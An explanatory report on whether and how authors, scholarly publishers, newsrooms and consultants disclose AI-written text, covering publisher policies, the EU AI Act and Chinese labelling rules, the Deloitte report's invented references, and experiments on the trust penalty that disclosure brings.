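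Cindy Spiegel, who co-runs the independent publisher Spiegel & Grau, can imagine publishing AI work that she found exceptional, but only with a clear disclaimer, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report. She doesn't expect to find much that is original.

Readers learn much less from an ordinary acknowledgement. Steven Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgements of *The Future of Truth* that he had used ChatGPT and Claude "during the research, writing and editing process", according to his statement to the *New York Times*, which Currier reproduces on an ethics blog. That wording could cover anything from finding sources to drafting chapters. The disclosure follows the Guild's advice on where to disclose, but it would not have helped readers identify which passages came from a chatbot or which quotations to doubt.

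Hart, by contrast, has given specifics about her method in interviews, but the Amazon store pages for her romances have no label disclosing it to buyers.

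## What must authors of scholarly work, news and reports disclose?

Scholarly publishers mostly ask authors to disclose AI drafting, and some forbid such drafting. Newsrooms set their own rules, which range from a ban to no restrictions. European Union law has required a visible label on some AI-written text since 2 August 2026, but a publisher can omit the label if a competent person has checked the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

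### Why a model cannot be an author

Scholarly publishers agree that a chatbot can't be an author. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, told journals not to accept one. According to Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's adaptation of the committee's rule, an author has to answer for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, and a model can't. Authors who use AI have to describe, in both the cover letter and the submitted work, how they used it.

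This rule settles who is accountable but not how much of the writing that person may hand over to a model. Under it, a researcher could sign for a paper in which a model composed every sentence. Publishers disagree about how much to allow, and most of them changed their policies in 2026. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI that also covers editors and reviewers, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026). In August, the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, issued new guidance that explains why it prohibits certain uses (NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026)). Elsevier revised its journal policies the same month (Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026)). A scholar may therefore start a book under one set of rules and submit it under another.

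### Nine kinds of AI use

Authors can't follow a rule on "AI use" without knowing what counts. The STM Association, a trade body for scholarly publishers, tried to supply a common vocabulary in STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). It divides the use of AI on a manuscript into nine activities. Four of them bear most directly on the text:

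| Activity | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Refining the language | Spelling and grammar checks on text that people mainly wrote |
| Writing or drafting | Generating text from prompts, significantly expanding or rewriting text, and summarising other works |
| Translation | Turning the author's own manuscript into another language for publication |
| Gathering references | Finding articles related to the research |

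Another four cover illustrations, charts, tidying data and tidying code. The final category is presenting machine-made material as genuine research results, which the association's 2023 guidelines recommend prohibiting. They also recommend not requiring authors to disclose language refinement.

The association asks each publisher to decide for itself, for every activity, whether authors may do it, whether they must declare it to editors and reviewers, and whether the published work must include a declaration for readers. For example, a publisher could permit AI translation and require a note to the editor but none in the book.

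The STM Association and Amazon distinguish refining from drafting differently. Amazon exempts an author's own draft from disclosure even if a model reworded every line, but the association would probably class that work as drafting because the model significantly rewrote the text. AI-edited prose can therefore count as either refining or drafting under the association's distinction, which sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

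### One chapter, several publishers

Suppose a historian gives a model twelve pages of notes with her argument, sources and quotations, and asks for a chapter. She receives 7,000 words, checks every reference, corrects the mistakes and rewrites about a third of the sentences. Under the STM Association's classification, she has used AI for drafting.

The University of Chicago Press does not let authors draft text with AI, even if they tell their editor. Its guidelines, revised on 21 October 2026, prohibit authors from using AI for "core authorial functions such as writing or rewriting text and generating arguments". Authors may use a model for online research, formatting citations and surface-level corrections of grammar and usage. But any author who uses generative AI to assist their writing must disclose it to the acquisitions editor at submission. Read literally, this rule covers even grammar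 corrections.

Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* grades uses of AI by risk, with the colours of a traffic light. Green covers help with expression, such as polishing the language or suggesting a structure. Amber covers uses that may influence interpretation or emphasis, including "extensive copy editing or writing support", and requires human checking and disclosure. Red covers uses that replace a person's judgement or hide the AI's role. The August 2026 version for journals, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), applies the same grades to authors, reviewers and editors.

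The historian's chapter doesn't fit this scheme exactly, but amber seems closest because the argument is hers and she verified the result. If her notes had only listed sources and the model had supplied the interpretation, presenting it as her own would have put her in the red zone. Elsewhere in the guidance, Springer Nature says that authors should not use AI to write entire manuscripts, so a whole book made this way would probably break the guidance even if the argument were hers. For the single chapter, she would have to declare the model's role in the acknowledgements, introduction or preface.

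The two publishers disagree about whether composing sentences is part of scholarship. Chicago wants readers to trust that a book is the author's own work, including its voice. Springer Nature mainly protects the reasoning and treats wording as something software can support. Each position is reasonable in some fields. A historian often makes her argument through how she narrates events, while a chemist reporting a measurement loses little if a model phrases it. Springer Nature's rule also helps researchers who write in a second language more, though Chicago's exception for grammar covers some of what they need.

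Other scholarly publishers fall between these two or draw the line by how much AI contributed. Oxford University Press now expects book and article authors to disclose any significant use of AI, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). Its earlier rules, as summarised in Enago's *Oxford University Press AI Guidelines*, were stricter about drafting. They required written permission for AI-created content and warned that authors might have to replace it. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* bars articles and chapters "generated by" AI but allows significant AI contributions if the author discloses them. Edinburgh University Press's *AI policy* requires authors to disclose every use of AI and to treat all output as a draft that a person must check.

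Monograph and textbook authors at UCL Press, the publishing house of University College London, complete an AI disclosure form, and the Press then advises them on what to tell readers. The Press updated its policy in July 2026 to explain the form. Textbook authors must also declare in their proposal how they intend to use AI. The Press advises them to write the main content themselves and use AI only for extras such as chapter summaries and self-assessment questions. If a model wrote the discussion questions, the book will include a note disclosing this.

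The table applies these policies to the historian's chapter, and to a chapter that she wrote herself and had a model correct for grammar.

| Publisher | Chapter drafted by a model from her notes | Her own chapter, grammar corrected by a model |
|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago Press | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosure to the editor |
| Springer Nature | Probably allowed, with disclosure to readers | Allowed, with a declaration |
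| Oxford University Press | Disclosure, as a significant use | Probably too minor to disclose |
| De Gruyter Brill | Refused if it counts as AI-generated, otherwise disclosure | No disclosure |
| UCL Press | Entry on the form | Allowed, as language improvement |
| Edinburgh University Press | Disclosure and human checking | Disclosure |

Most of the uncertain entries come from undefined words. Two careful authors could disagree about whether a model that rewrote three paragraphs made a "significant" contribution. The Open Library of Humanities, which publishes open-access journals, asks authors to disclose "substantial, known uses" (Everett, 2026, *New Artificial Intelligence Policy released by OLH*). Limiting disclosure to known uses is sensible because many word processors now have AI features that a writer can use without noticing. Edinburgh's rule avoids the question of how much use counts,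 but an author who follows it strictly will list many trivial uses, and a reader may struggle to find the one that matters.

### Checking what authors declare

The University of Chicago Press is unusually open about enforcement. It may run AI-detection software on a manuscript at any stage of publication, and its editors weigh the result alongside the author's disclosure and their own judgement. The contract bars the software company from keeping the text or training models on it, both of which some detectors do. Springer Nature warns peer reviewers of this risk and tells them that such tools are inappropriate for unpublished manuscripts.

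Detectors also work better with Chicago's rule than with most others, because Chicago bans both drafting and rewording, so it doesn't matter which of the two caused a flag. But Chicago permits light grammar correction, and detectors often flag text that a model has only lightly edited. An author who followed the rules could therefore still have to explain a flag, and her disclosure at submission would be useful evidence in her favour.

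UCL Press reserves the right to investigate suspected undeclared AI use but does not name a method for doing so. De Gruyter Brill advises authors to document which tools they use, and how, from the beginning of a project, a record few could reconstruct from memory two years later.

### Undisclosed AI as a reason to retract

The 2025 guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, recommend retracting (formally withdrawing) published papers that contain any form of misrepresentation, and list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" alongside fraud and fictitious authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

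Read literally, this would cover a paper whose author forgot to disclose using a chatbot to correct punctuation. Journals could hardly apply it that way, because undisclosed use is so common that they would have to retract a large part of the recent literature.

Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes retraction as the response to clear evidence that findings are unreliable or misrepresented. A correction is enough for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and has no link to misconduct. Failing to disclose that an LLM polished the language looks more like grounds for a correction, while hiding that one wrote the analysis looks more like grounds for retraction, particularly if the journal had asked for disclosure.

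Journals also need evidence before they can do either. Zhou and Soulière, who both advise or sit on the council of COPE but write in their own names, propose treating suspected AI use like a suspected conflict of interest that nobody can prove:

1. The editor writes to the authors in a neutral tone, notes that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance, and asks them to clarify. The authors then update their disclosure statement.
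2. The editor makes clear that the aim is transparency and doesn't reject a paper on suspicion alone.
3. If the authors can't resolve the concern, the editor may reject the paper. Evidence of research misconduct may justify going to their university.

This procedure gives authors the hearing that several novelists did not get in 2026. It works best where the journal permits AI drafting, because an honest author can then add the missing disclosure in a sentence. An author who acknowledged AI drafting to the University of Chicago Press would be admitting a breach. The third step also has a weakness, since an author who used no AI has no sure way to resolve the concern.

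Zhou and Soulière expect journals to move from catching AI text to checking whether authors followed disclosure rules. They treat a detector's result as a reason to investigate further, alongside signs such as invented references, manipulated images or suspicious email addresses. These other signs are more useful to a journal than style because they bear on whether the research is sound.

### Newsrooms

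News organisations have no equivalent of the ICMJE, so each decides for itself. In August 2023, the Associated Press told its staff not to use generative AI to create publishable content. They had to treat anything a model produced as unvetted source material, which they could learn from as long as they confirmed every fact elsewhere. In guidance from early 2025, the *New York Times* let staff use AI to suggest headlines, edits and interview questions, but not to draft or significantly revise an article.

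*The Guardian*'s principles, published in June 2023, required a specific benefit, human oversight and a senior editor's permission before a journalist could include significant AI-generated elements. The paper also promised to be open with readers about such use. In September 2025 the media newsletter *Status* reported that *Business Insider* had allowed its journalists to write first drafts with AI and did not expect to tell readers.

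| Organisation and date of the rule | First draft by a model | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2023 | Forbidden | No label needed, as there should be no such text |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | Forbidden | The same |
| *The Guardian*, 2023 | Only with senior permission | The paper promises to tell them |
| *Business Insider*, 2025 | Allowed | Reportedly nothing |

These rules apply to an organisation's own staff, but much of what a newspaper prints comes from others. Guest contributors, as noted earlier, are the heaviest users of AI on the opinion pages of large American papers. A paper that forbids its reporters to draft with AI can still publish a senator's AI-drafted column unless it also asks guest authors whether they used it. Many newspapers have no public AI policy for guest authors to follow.

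### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A consultant's report can influence policy without passing through a journal or newsroom. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the review for about A$440,000.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, some of them attributed to real academics. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment about "robodebt", an earlier government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

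In October the department published a corrected version without the quotation and the false references. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran on the department's cloud account. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations still stood.

Deloitte's report contained false references, and Deloitte used a language model in preparing it. Deloitte did not say that the model caused the errors, although language models are known to invent references. It is also not known whether a model drafted the report's prose, rather than finding sources or helping with the technical analysis. A disclosure in the STM Association's terms would have distinguished these uses, because the association treats drafting and gathering references as different activities.

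Readers learned about the model three months late, and only after an outsider had checked the footnotes. Journals can enforce their rules by refusing or retracting a paper, but a consultant's duties depend mainly on the contract. A client who wants to know about AI use before publication has to ask for that in the contract, and probably also ask who will check the references.

### The EU's duty to mark text

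European Union law now adds to these private rules. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that puts an AI system on the market. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses one professionally.

The provider must mark the system's output in a form that software can read. This requirement led to the text watermarks that began to appear in August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the details, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

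Providers don't have to mark text that their system has only edited in a standard way or hasn't substantially altered. The Commission exempts grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. Providers do have to mark summaries, as well as rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. Text that mixes human and AI writing also counts as synthetic, so a provider can't leave it unmarked just because a person wrote part of it.

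The Commission treats translation very differently from Amazon, which requires authors to declare an AI translation even if a person wrote the original. Both approaches can be reasonable because they address different questions: where the published words came from, for Amazon, and whether the system changed the meaning of what a person said, for the Commission.

The guidelines also require providers to give people who may be exposed to the text a way to check it. Current practice falls short of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their checks. The Commission lets providers rely on their own tools until there are common standards, which were still unfinished on 2 December, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Watermarking very short texts is also a problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina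 Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, said watermarks harm quality only in texts below about 150 words.

### The EU's duty to label text

Any deployer who professionally publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. These matters include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and scientific or cultural developments that people may want to debate.

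The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The table gives the Commission's examples, some slightly shortened.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| AI-generated fantasy novel | Not needed, because it doesn't inform the public on such matters |
| AI summary of a news article, checked by the editor-in-chief of a newspaper that takes responsibility | Not needed |
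| AI translation of a person's article, reviewed by a person | Not needed |
| AI articles edited by another AI system, then given a quick grammar check by a person | Needed |
| AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person reviewed | Needed |

Under the Commission's standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking does not count, nor does a written editorial policy that nobody applies or the signature of an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. The exemption lapses if the publisher has AI substantively rework the text after an editor has approved it. The publisher should also make public who is responsible and how to contact them, for example on a book's copyright page.

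Under this standard, a report like Deloitte's published in the EU today would concern public administration and so would need a label unless someone had reviewed it properly. A firm that failed to catch a made-up court quotation would find it hard to claim a proper review.

Most scholarly articles will not need the label, because the Commission names academic peer review as an example of human review. A peer-reviewed paper drafted by a model could therefore lawfully carry no notice to readers and still break the journal's own rules. News organisations can also avoid the label easily, because they may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

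The rule is less clear for self-published nonfiction. The Commission's climate book needs a label because no competent person reviewed it, which suggests that an author who knows the subject might not need one if she reviews the machine's draft herself and takes responsibility for it under her own name. The guidelines don't settle whether that is enough. Under them, a platform that only distributes other people's books is not a deployer, so the duty would fall on the author and not on Amazon. The duty can also apply to authors outside Europe. An American who authorises the sale of an AI-written guide to vaccines in Amazon's German store would be covered, since she has directed the text to readers in the EU.

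The Commission describes the law's purpose as helping people make informed decisions by telling them where content came from. Yet under the exemption, a newspaper may print an unlabeled article written entirely by a model if an editor has checked it. In effect, a label means that nobody competent has vouched for the text. There is a good argument for this, because readers of a flood warning mainly need it to be right and need someone to answer for it if it is wrong. But the law doesn't help readers who object to machine-written journalism in itself.

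### Dates, fines and the code of practice

The EU delayed only the marking duty in Article 50, not the duty to label. The delay came from an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 and also moved several of the Act's other deadlines, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. It applied only to systems already on the market before 2 August. Their providers' grace period ended on 2 December, when fines became possible, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

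| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Deployers label public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers mark output of systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers mark output of older systems | 2 December 2026 |

The labelling requirement applies only to text published on or after 2 August. It includes text that a model generated before that date, so it could apply to a book that had been in production for months.

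The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a small press with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities enforce the rules and can act on complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Poland's office began work on 28 October and, according to 凤凰网科技, was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up.

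Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and published on 10 June. The code has one part on marking and another on labelling, and it offers an optional icon for publishers to put on AI text. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the code adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A publisher that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its labels are good enough.

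### China's labelling rules

China's rules took effect almost a year earlier, on 1 September 2025, and cover far more text. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. They require an explicit label that people can see, such as a notice at the beginning or end of a text, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that made it.

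Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform also has to declare it. The platform labels content as AI-generated if the metadata shows this, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds other traces of generation but no such metadata or declaration.

These rules apply to text on any subject, even if an editor has checked it. A fantasy novel that a model wrote would need a declaration on a Chinese platform, but the EU would not require one. The Chinese approach gives readers more information about a text's origin but less about whether anyone has verified its content.

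It also depends heavily on honest users. A file's metadata is lost when someone copies the words into a new document, and a user can obtain text without the visible notice by accepting responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record of the transaction for at least six months. If the user doesn't declare that the text is generated, the platform can only look for other traces. When those traces are in the style of the prose, the platform is relying on a detector, and it could label a person's own work "suspected" because she writes like a model.

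## Why do few authors disclose, and what does disclosure cost them?

Many authors don't know which uses of AI they are supposed to declare. Many also expect readers, reviewers or editors to think less of them if they declare using AI, and experiments suggest they are usually right. People tend to trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, and they often rate a story lower when they believe a model wrote it, even if the text is the same.

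### Uncertainty about what counts

In September 2026 Oxford University Press (OUP) published a global survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Research Information reports that 74% were unclear about which uses of AI they should disclose in academic work. Their uncertainty is understandable, since some publishers require a declaration for grammar correction and others don't. About 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work, and only 36% said they recorded their use of AI during research.

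Disclosure rules can achieve less when many researchers keep no records of their AI use. A researcher who spent 18 months on a paper with a chatbot's help and kept no notes can't say accurately which passages it reworded, even if she wants to. But some of the 64% without records may not need any, because 35% of researchers in the arts and humanities, and 15–18% in other fields, never use AI in their research.

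The researchers strongly supported greater transparency, so opposition in principle doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to disclosure. The survey doesn't show how many of the worried 44% withheld disclosure. A 2025 *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers comes closer to measuring behaviour. Relatively few had used AI to help prepare a manuscript, but those who had often said they didn't disclose it (Library Learning Space, 2025).

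### A romance author's advice

BookBub, a book promotion service, surveyed more than 1,200 authors and found that about a third were using generative AI for tasks such as plotting, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. Some novelists choose not to disclose this for business reasons. Coral Hart, the romance author with more than 370 AI-drafted titles, advises others not to disclose AI use unless the law requires it, because she says authors who do "get death threats, they get called names, they're ousted". Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her advice from a *Guardian* feature published that November.

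Hart follows her own advice and hides her AI use under her current pen names. She told The Straits Times that she has received abuse and death threats. Her reasoning concerns readers, but an author who also hid AI use on Amazon's confidential upload form would break the company's rules. Hart also has a commercial interest in the subject, since she teaches courses on producing books with AI and is launching software for AI authors.

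Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a publishing house that produces only AI-generated novels, agrees with Hart about the market. She says a book "sells just fine" if the author hides the AI use. Yet her company puts a disclaimer on its Amazon pages. Comparing its sales with those of similar unlabelled novels would be a fairly direct way to measure how a label affects sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues couldn't make that comparison in their study of self-published fiction, because none of the novels disclosed AI use.

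### Disclosure and trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. They compared trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. Ober (2025) puts the number of participants at more than 5,000 in the university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, while Dibia gives more than 3,000. Participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

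Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust also fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. An author who discloses only that a chatbot corrected her commas may therefore still lose some trust.

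In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so they see work done with AI as less legitimate. The loss of trust was slightly smaller among people with a positive view of technology. According to Dibia, trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use, so an author loses trust even when she only confirms what her readers had guessed.

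Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. Ober gives no figure for this drop, so an author deciding whether to stay silent cannot tell from these experiments how much worse exposure is than disclosure.

The examples in the two accounts concern teachers, advertisers, designers and job applicants. A reader doesn't depend on a novelist the way a client depends on a designer, so these percentages may not apply to fiction.

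### The same words under different labels

In experiments on fiction, everyone reads the same text and the researchers change only what they say about its author. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants who believed AI was involved rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The penalty also applied when they believed a person had written the text with a model's help. The researchers could not reliably reduce it by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human or presenting the work as a collaboration. The penalty came largely from a sense that the writing was less authentic.

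In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how labels affect a direct choice between two texts. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and the researchers had GPT-4 retell it in 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version, Queneau's or GPT-4's, better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

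| What the judges saw | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels, with GPT-4's text credited to Queneau | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up a human prejudice in training. If a publisher or prize used a chatbot to rank submissions and showed it the authors' AI statements, disclosure might therefore lower a submission's ranking more than it would with human readers.

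One newer experiment found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. On a scale of 1 to 7, the stories scored 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author. The gap between the two names is 0.2 points, or about 4%, but with roughly 80 people in each group, chance alone could shift it by about 0.4 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with no penalty and with one of 6%.

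The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into a story. They estimated that it took 148 minutes to write if the label named a human author and 6 minutes if it named Claude. Readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. Readers with a poor opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's, while the label made little or no difference to those with a good opinion. How much an author loses by disclosing probably depends a good deal on who her readers are.

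### Blind comparisons with expert writers

Many readers like unlabelled machine prose at least as much as a trained writer's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes (MFAs) and three AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. MFA-trained readers and college-educated general readers then compared a human excerpt with a machine one without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they judged the machine excerpt better written. The first row is calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

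| How the model learned the author's style | 28 MFA-trained readers | 516 general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and sample passages | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the MFA writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That price excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a coherent book. The test covered only short passages, and the human writers were imitating someone else's style instead of using their own. General readers often disagreed about which excerpt was better, so the 70% reflects a loose preference among people with different tastes.

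Even so, this gives an author with such a model a strong reason not to disclose. Readers tend to like the prose, and detectors rarely flag it. Her own disclosure might put readers off, and it is the only such risk she controls.

### What book buyers say and do

In a 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 56% wanted to be told about any AI contribution to a book, and another 19% wanted to be told if AI had helped with at least 10% of the content. About 61% said they would feel less fulfilled if they learned that AI had written a book they had read.

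In *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, Manewitsch, Kalb and Kaiser showed about 1,100 American adults mock shop pages for two new books in their favourite genre, one labelled as written by a person and the other by AI. Participants preferred the book labelled as human-written and were willing to pay more for it, though the gap was smaller for nonfiction. Of the explanations the researchers tested, how much effort participants thought the author had made best accounted for the difference.

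Once people have started reading, the label may matter less. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, gave more than 650 people the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half knew that AI had written it, and the others believed it was Brown's. Those who knew rated the story as more predictable and less authentic. But both groups were willing to give up the same amount of money, or do the same amount of dull transcription work, to read the ending. Almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story.

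The two experiments are compatible, because Manewitsch and colleagues' participants had only a shop page, while Abel and Johnson's had already read half the story. Real customers usually decide from the shop page, although a preview lets them read part of the book first. A label on the shop page may therefore cost an author more than a note at the back of the book.

Suspicion alone doesn't necessarily ruin a book's rating. In Dibia's 2026 study of Amazon bestsellers, the book most often accused of being written by AI still averaged 4.1 stars, though half of its critical reviews made that accusation.

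### When silence pays

An author who has used AI and is thinking only of her own interests faces a choice between a certain cost and an uncertain one. Let D be what she loses by disclosing, E what she loses if someone exposes her after she stays silent, and p the probability of exposure. Silence pays when:

p × E < D

Dividing both sides by E shows that an author can expect to lose less by staying silent whenever the probability of exposure is below D/E. The table uses invented figures for three authors and gives each loss as a share of the work's value to its author.

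| Author | Loss from disclosing (D) | Loss if exposed (E) | Silence pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published novelist whose label puts off a fifth of buyers | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Novelist whose publisher refuses all books with AI text | 100% | 200% | 50% |
| Researcher whose journal permits AI drafting | 5% | 200% | 2.5% |

A novelist facing a complete ban on LLM use has the strongest motive to hide it, because she would lose her contract if she disclosed it. Researchers have the weakest motive, since disclosure does them little harm and a retraction could damage their careers.

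The probability of exposure, p, is the chance that someone checks the text, the check identifies it as LLM-drafted and someone acts on the result. If the chances of these three steps are 10%, 90% and 50%, p is 4.5%. At that level, both novelists would stay silent and the researcher would disclose. If the text came from a fine-tuned model that detectors catch only 3% of the time, p would fall to 0.15%, and all three would stay silent.

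The risk also builds up over time, because a published book stays available while detectors change. A 3% chance of exposure each year comes to about 26% over ten years. That is enough to reverse the self-published novelist's decision, though she might not give much weight to a scandal in 2036.

This calculation doesn't explain every author's choice. Some would disclose even if it hurt them, because they think hiding AI use is wrong. Others don't disclose because they don't know that a rule applies to them, which is probably true of many of the 74% in OUP's survey.

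### Mandatory disclosure

Schilke and Reimann suggest that a compulsory rule can work if the organisation enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors, because people fear exposure by a third party. With just a 4.5% chance of exposure, the self-published novelist would disclose only if she stood to lose more than about 4.4 times the book's value by being caught (20% ÷ 4.5%).

The strongest objection is that authors wrongly flagged by a detector would face the same penalty. Checking every book instead would raise p to 45% in this example, so a much smaller penalty would be enough, but it would also lead to more false accusations. Jane Friedman warns that literary organisations that can't afford detection software would need staff or freelancers to look for signs of AI use, and would turn into "the AI police". Certification by an outside company wouldn't necessarily avoid false accusations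 either. One service she names, Verify My Writing, relies on Pangram, so it would repeat any mistakes Pangram makes.

If labels for readers were compulsory, readers would also still penalize authors who disclosed honestly, and a law requiring labels would extend that penalty to more books. Confidential disclosure avoids much of this. Amazon's form does almost no harm to an author's standing with her readers, because they never see her answer. If Amazon published the declarations, as the Authors Guild hopes, readers would learn more from each honest answer, but authors would have more reason to give a false one.

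### An accountability statement

Avi Staiman proposes, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (early 2026), that journals stop asking authors to describe how they used AI. Authors would instead tick the tasks for which they used it, and only where the use could affect whether others can reproduce the research. Statistical analysis and data cleaning would need a declaration. Drafting, editing and translating text would not. Every author would also affirm three things:

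1. She takes full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations, whatever tools she used.
2. AI tools did not replace her judgement in analytical decisions.
3. The work meets the journal's standards for reproducibility and integrity.

Staiman would impose no penalty for undisclosed AI help with writing unless there was evidence of misconduct or deception. Journals would retract a paper only if AI use led to something like invented data, analyses that nobody can reproduce or a deceptive account of the results. They would also say plainly that AI use isn't a reason for rejection.

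Under this approach, authors would not have to disclose AI help with prose, so they would avoid the penalty for disclosing it. This is more promising than telling reviewers not to mind AI, since Raj, Berg and Seamans found no framing that reliably reduced readers' bias. It would also help researchers who write in English as an additional language. Staiman runs an editing company for such researchers, so he has a professional interest in the issue.

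Critics say a framework based on responsibility "lacks teeth". Staiman replies that journals should punish bad research, not the tool behind it, which is reasonable for a laboratory paper that others can repeat. A harder objection to answer is that the statement gives no information about the writing. A historian who took her narrative from a model could sign the first and third points as easily as one who wrote every sentence, and only her conscience would stop her from signing the second. The proposal is even less useful to publishers of novels, because nobody can reproduce a novel and readers pay for its wording.

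### Clearer thresholds

A publisher could state exactly when authors must disclose AI use, for example once a model has drafted 10% of the text, or even a single sentence. This would address the uncertainty reported in OUP's survey, and authors who use AI lightly would not have to guess whether to disclose it.

Nobody can reliably measure what percentage of a text a model wrote, so a disclosure rule based on a percentage has the same weakness as the 5% limit in the Authors Guild's model clause. A rule about tasks, such as "declare any paragraph that a model drafted", is easier to follow because an author is more likely to remember what she asked a model to do than how many of its words survived. Clear rules don't reduce the trust that authors lose by disclosing, since trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when people said that AI had only proofread their work. If YouGov's 56%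 is a guide, most readers would also want to know about uses that the rules don't require authors to declare.

### An end to asking

If AI help becomes as ordinary as a spellchecker, readers would learn very little from a label, and publishers could stop asking for one. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust could be smaller in workplaces where people regard AI use as normal, but they don't know whether it will fade by itself. Abel and Johnson's participants paid as much to finish a story they knew was by AI, which gives some support to the view that buyers care less than they say.

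Many buyers, however, say they care who did the work, and they can't act on that preference without disclosure. Without it, authors who write every sentence themselves would also lose out, because only a voluntary mark, which dishonest authors can use too, would distinguish their books from generated ones. U.S. trade publishers would still have to keep asking authors about LLM use, because they need the answer for copyright registration.
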